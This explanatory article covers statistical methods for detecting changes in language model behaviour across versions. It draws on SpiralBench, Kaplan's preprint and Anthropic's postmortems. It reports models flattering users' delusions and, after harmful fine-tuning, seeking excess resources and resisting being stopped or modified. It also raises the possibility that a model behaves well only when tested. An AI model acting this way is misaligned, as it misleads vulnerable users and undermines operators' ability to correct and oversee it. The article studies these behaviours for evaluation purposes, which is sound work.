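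Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Further training can easily change the behaviour while leaving the capability intact. They accept that this is little comfort to a business whose software stops working because of three quotation marks. A tester should therefore report both coding scores, one to show whether existing software will break and the other to show whether the model still writes good code. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, similarly said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

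### One name, two months apart

OpenAI labelled the March and June versions separately, so users could tell which one they were getting. Some model names instead point to whichever version the provider currently prefers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 under such a name in October 2025 and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, a project that had tested it under the same name in August.

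SpiralBench ran 20-turn conversations from 30 opening prompts. Kimi K2 played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and ChatGPT replied. A third model graded each reply for negative behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. The comparison covers the 14 prompts that both projects used. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October, it showed more positive behaviour than negative, by a similar factor.

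Neither project ran the conversations twice in the same month, so the amount of random variation between runs is unknown. It could be large, because an early difference in a conversation can affect every later turn. For the same reason, the relevant sample size is the 14 conversations, not the 280 replies. The two projects may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. But the results for an older model, ChatGPT-4o, were about the same in both months, and a change in the grader or the simulated user would probably have affected both models. A real change in ChatGPT-5 is therefore the most likely explanation.

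Testers should date their results and repeat important tests. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change this much under one name. That goes too far, since ChatGPT-4o's results held up for two months.

The same model also behaved differently through the API, the interface that programmers use, than on the chat website. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less. A shift measured through one may therefore not match what people experience through the other.

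### Counting the outcomes that changed

Software companies use regression tests, which run a fixed set of cases on the old and new versions of a program, to check that an update hasn't broken anything. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple version for systems built on language models:

*D* = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

The outcomes are broad categories, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. Abbas and colleagues point out that a difference isn't necessarily a fault, and that *D* doesn't detect changes in an answer's content. But their formula doesn't account for run-to-run variation, so even an unchanged system can have a high *D*.

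Suppose a customer service system handles 800 out of 1,000 test requests the same way every time. The other 200 are borderline, and it passes each of them to a person half the time. Two runs of the unchanged system will differ on about 100 requests, giving a *D* of 10%. Then an update makes the system pass on borderline requests 70% of the time. The old and new versions will also differ on about 100 requests (200 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7)), so *D* is still 10%, although staff now receive about 40 more.

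Repeated runs of the old version disagree on 10% of all requests, and repeated runs of the new one disagree on 8.4%. Subtracting this noise floor from the disagreement between the two versions leaves only 0.8 percentage points. The change is easier to see in how often each version produces each outcome, as the share of requests passed to a person has risen from 10% to 14%.

A company may prefer to set a minimum standard for an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests writing down what an application needs from a model, grouping the tests by type of risk, and rejecting any update that falls below a threshold in any group. The grouping matters because an update can raise the average score while breaking things that used to work. In the paper's example, code that works with a database must pass more than 95% of its tests.

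Such a threshold will sometimes give the wrong result. If the group contains 100 independent tests and the model's true pass rate is 97%, the model will miss the threshold 18% of the time even though it hasn't changed. If an update lowers the true pass rate to 92%, the model will still pass 9% of the time. Requiring a perfect score is even stricter. A model that formats each answer correctly 99% of the time will fail a set of 50 formatting tests about 40% of the time.

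Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't base their thresholds on statistics. They tried the method by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times, and some prompts passed in one run and failed in the next. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4 passed all the tests on a database task one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. This is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model that fails a test a fifth of the time will still pass it five times in a row 33% of the time.

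### Kaplan's instrument

In a preprint dated October 2026, Kaplan combines most of the missing controls in one procedure. It measures whether further training has changed a model's tendencies in three areas:

- Self-interest: whether the model declines chances to gain more resources, access or influence than its task needs.
- Oversight: whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator.
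- Harmful requests: whether it refuses them.

The first two areas have 30 basic questions each, and every question comes in six wordings. The third has 35 single requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts the replies into categories. On self-interest, for example, a reply is classed as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging, and only declining counts as acceptable. The score is the percentage of acceptable replies.

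To check the measurement method, Kaplan then created shifts with a known cause. He trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0 to 100% across the training sets, and the remaining answers were correct. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same, so only this share differed.

Most comparisons use the model trained only on correct advice as the reference, because even harmless training can change a model. After training on correct advice, Qwen refused harmful requests at a rate 31 points lower than the original model when it answered without reasoning first. Using the original as the reference would have made that drop look like an effect of the harmful advice. But a business that wants to know whether its own training did any damage needs to compare its model with both the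 original and the one trained on correct advice, as Kaplan recommends.

Each model answers every wording twice, and comparing the two sets of answers provides the null test. The intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases for self-interest, 1 of 40 for oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests, about as many as chance would produce.

To compare a trained model with the reference model, the software subtracts the reference model's score on each wording from the trained model's score. It then draws 30 basic questions at random, allowing repeats, and averages the differences over all their wordings. It repeats the draw 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. Treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

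The check on the scorer was more limited, using a sample of only 60 replies. Kaplan labelled 20 of them and an AI assistant labelled all 60. The scorer agreed with the reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position.

### What the instrument can detect and rule out

For self-interest, the minimum detectable difference was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Qwen with reasoning on gives an acceptable answer about 95% of the time, so its replies vary little, but its score has almost no room to rise.

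Asking more questions would make smaller differences detectable, but halving the minimum detectable difference takes four times as many questions. In the least precise of these comparisons, the minimum was 10.8 points. Lowering it to 5 would take 140 basic questions instead of 30 (30 × (10.8/5)²). The test of harmful requests used only 35 single requests, so its minimum detectable difference was 11 to 23 points.

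When a comparison finds no significant shift, Kaplan also calculates how large a shift would still be consistent with the data. This bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The table shows three results for self-interest, none of them statistically significant.

| Comparison | Measured shift | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful against all correct | −1.2 points | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
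| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful against all correct | −4.7 points | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |
| Llama, all correct against the original model | −2.2 points | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |

The first result is fairly good evidence that any shift was small, while the second is compatible with a fall of 9 points. Reporting both as "no significant change" would hide this difference.

Even the first bound is somewhat too narrow, because it leaves out variation between servers. Kaplan ran the two models in that comparison on different rented servers, and the original Qwen's score varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another. The null test couldn't detect this variation because it compared samples from the same server.

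A single overall score would have hidden most of the effect. In a preliminary run on seven areas of behaviour, training on harmful advice alone lowered Qwen's overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16. Kaplan had noticed these two areas because their shifts were large, and such results tend to shrink when repeated, so he wrote new questions for the main study. In that study, the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

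### The same model with and without reasoning

Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and a user can switch this off. Kaplan tested the same trained models with reasoning on and off. The table shows the shift in self-interest compared with training on correct advice, and how often each model gave harmful answers to 240 medical questions that weren't in its training data.

| Harmful share of training | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on | Harmful medical answers, off |
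|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

A tester who left reasoning on would have found nothing wrong with the model trained on 75% harmful advice. With reasoning off, the same model gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than the reference model. Kaplan interprets this to mean that reasoning hid a change the model had already learned. Readings of the model's internal activity support this, since training on 75% harmful advice moved them about 71% as far as training on 100% did. However, training on correct advice had moved those readings about twice as far as the harmful content then did, so they are a poor guide to harm on their own.

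A small amount of reasoning removed most of the shift. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, the shift at 75% was 4.7 points, compared with 20.9 points with no reasoning in the same experiment. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, also seemed to reduce the shift, but by less than half as much, and this result is uncertain.

One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Reasoning also raises every version's score towards 100%, which makes differences harder to see, but that couldn't hide a shift of 30 points. Kaplan found little sign that the model reasoned towards a bad answer and then concealed it. At 75%, only 6 of 349 replies had unacceptable reasoning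 followed by an acceptable answer.

The result with reasoning on also depends on how the tester handles unfinished replies. The trained models often reasoned until they ran out of tokens, and in the main test Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. When he instead stopped the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a shift of about 4 points was detectable at 75%.

The advice to test a reasoning model with reasoning both on and off seems sound, because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. The size of the effect may not carry over to other models. The study has one author and covers two small models, only one of which can reason, and most of the shares of harmful answers come from a single training run. The training was also designed to cause harm, whereas a provider's ordinary updates may cause smaller or different shifts. The questions also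 look like test questions. Answers to those that looked most like a test shifted no less than answers to the others, but a model that deliberately behaved well when tested could still escape detection.

### Faults that evaluations missed

Anthropic has described two periods in which its Claude models got worse for some users. Its reports offer a rare inside view of real changes, though they are the company's own account.

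According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three separate faults overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, an error on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the replies.
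- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the processor. It sometimes removed the likeliest token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on things like how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. The reports also conflicted, because many users saw nothing wrong. The company's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It has since said it will run evaluations continuously on the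 systems that serve users.

The second period affected Claude Code, a programming tool, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes:

| Date in 2026 | What changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The default amount of reasoning fell from high to medium, to reduce delays | Users found the tool less intelligent |
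| 26 March | The software was meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour's break, but deleted it on every later turn | The tool became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices |
| 16 April | A new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of replies | The quality of its code fell |

The API wasn't affected, so no number of prompts sent through it would have revealed the fault. The faulty deletion also happened only in conversations that had been left idle for an hour, which few automated tests would include. An unrelated display change hid the fault in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

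Before introducing the length limit, Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline. After the complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in both models tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, but its appearance in both models makes chance less likely. Anthropic doesn't say how many questions the evaluations contained. If the drop was from 80% to 77%, the earlier calculation suggests an unpaired test would need about 2,900 questions per version to detect it reliably.

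In both periods, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. But users would make some complaints even if the model hadn't changed. In 2023, many people were convinced that GPT-4 had deteriorated, and Narayanan and Kapoor note a popular alternative explanation, that people notice more of a model's limitations the longer they use it. A rise in complaints is a good reason to test a model, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has changed.

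### How a rare fault gets lost in an average

Suppose a model normally succeeds on 80% of requests, and a fault affects a share *f* of them. If every affected answer fails, the success rate becomes 0.80 × (1 − *f*). That assumption is deliberately extreme, since Anthropic says Claude often recovers from mistakes. With *f* at 0.8%, the share of misdirected requests in early August, the success rate falls to 79.36%, a drop of 0.64 points. The number of requests needed to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level is

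*n* = 2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.7936 × 0.2064)/0.0064²

which is about 62,000 in each period, without pairing. With *f* at 16%, as in the worst hour, the success rate falls by 12.8 points to 67.2%, and about 180 requests per period are enough.

| Share of requests affected | Share of affected answers spoiled | Fall in success rate | Requests needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | All | 0.64 points | about 62,000 |
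| 0.8% | Half | 0.32 points | about 246,000 |
| 16% | All | 12.8 points | about 180 |
| 16% | Half | 6.4 points | about 680 |

Here, an answer counts as spoiled if the fault turns it from a success into a failure. Asking the same questions in both periods would reduce the 62,000 to about 20,000 if identical runs disagreed on 10% of the questions.

These figures also assume that the fault affects each request independently. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. If a tester sends thousands of requests in 20 long conversations and each conversation stays on one server, the chance that all 20 avoid a fault with a rate of 0.8% is 85% (0.992²⁰). Sending more requests in the same conversations wouldn't change this, so the tester needs many separate conversations, preferably from different accounts and at different times of day.

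A fault that barely moves the average can still reach many people. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during a routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even if each request had only a constant, independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of meeting the fault at least once. Because the routing was sticky, meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, some of those affected would have had a run of bad replies.

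Looking for a specific symptom can take far fewer requests than measuring the success rate. If a fault put Thai characters into 0.8% of replies to English prompts, and they never appeared otherwise, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply in about 375 independent requests. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters after the 2025 faults. Such a check finds only symptoms that someone thought to look for, so it wouldn't have caught the tool's forgetfulness in 2026.
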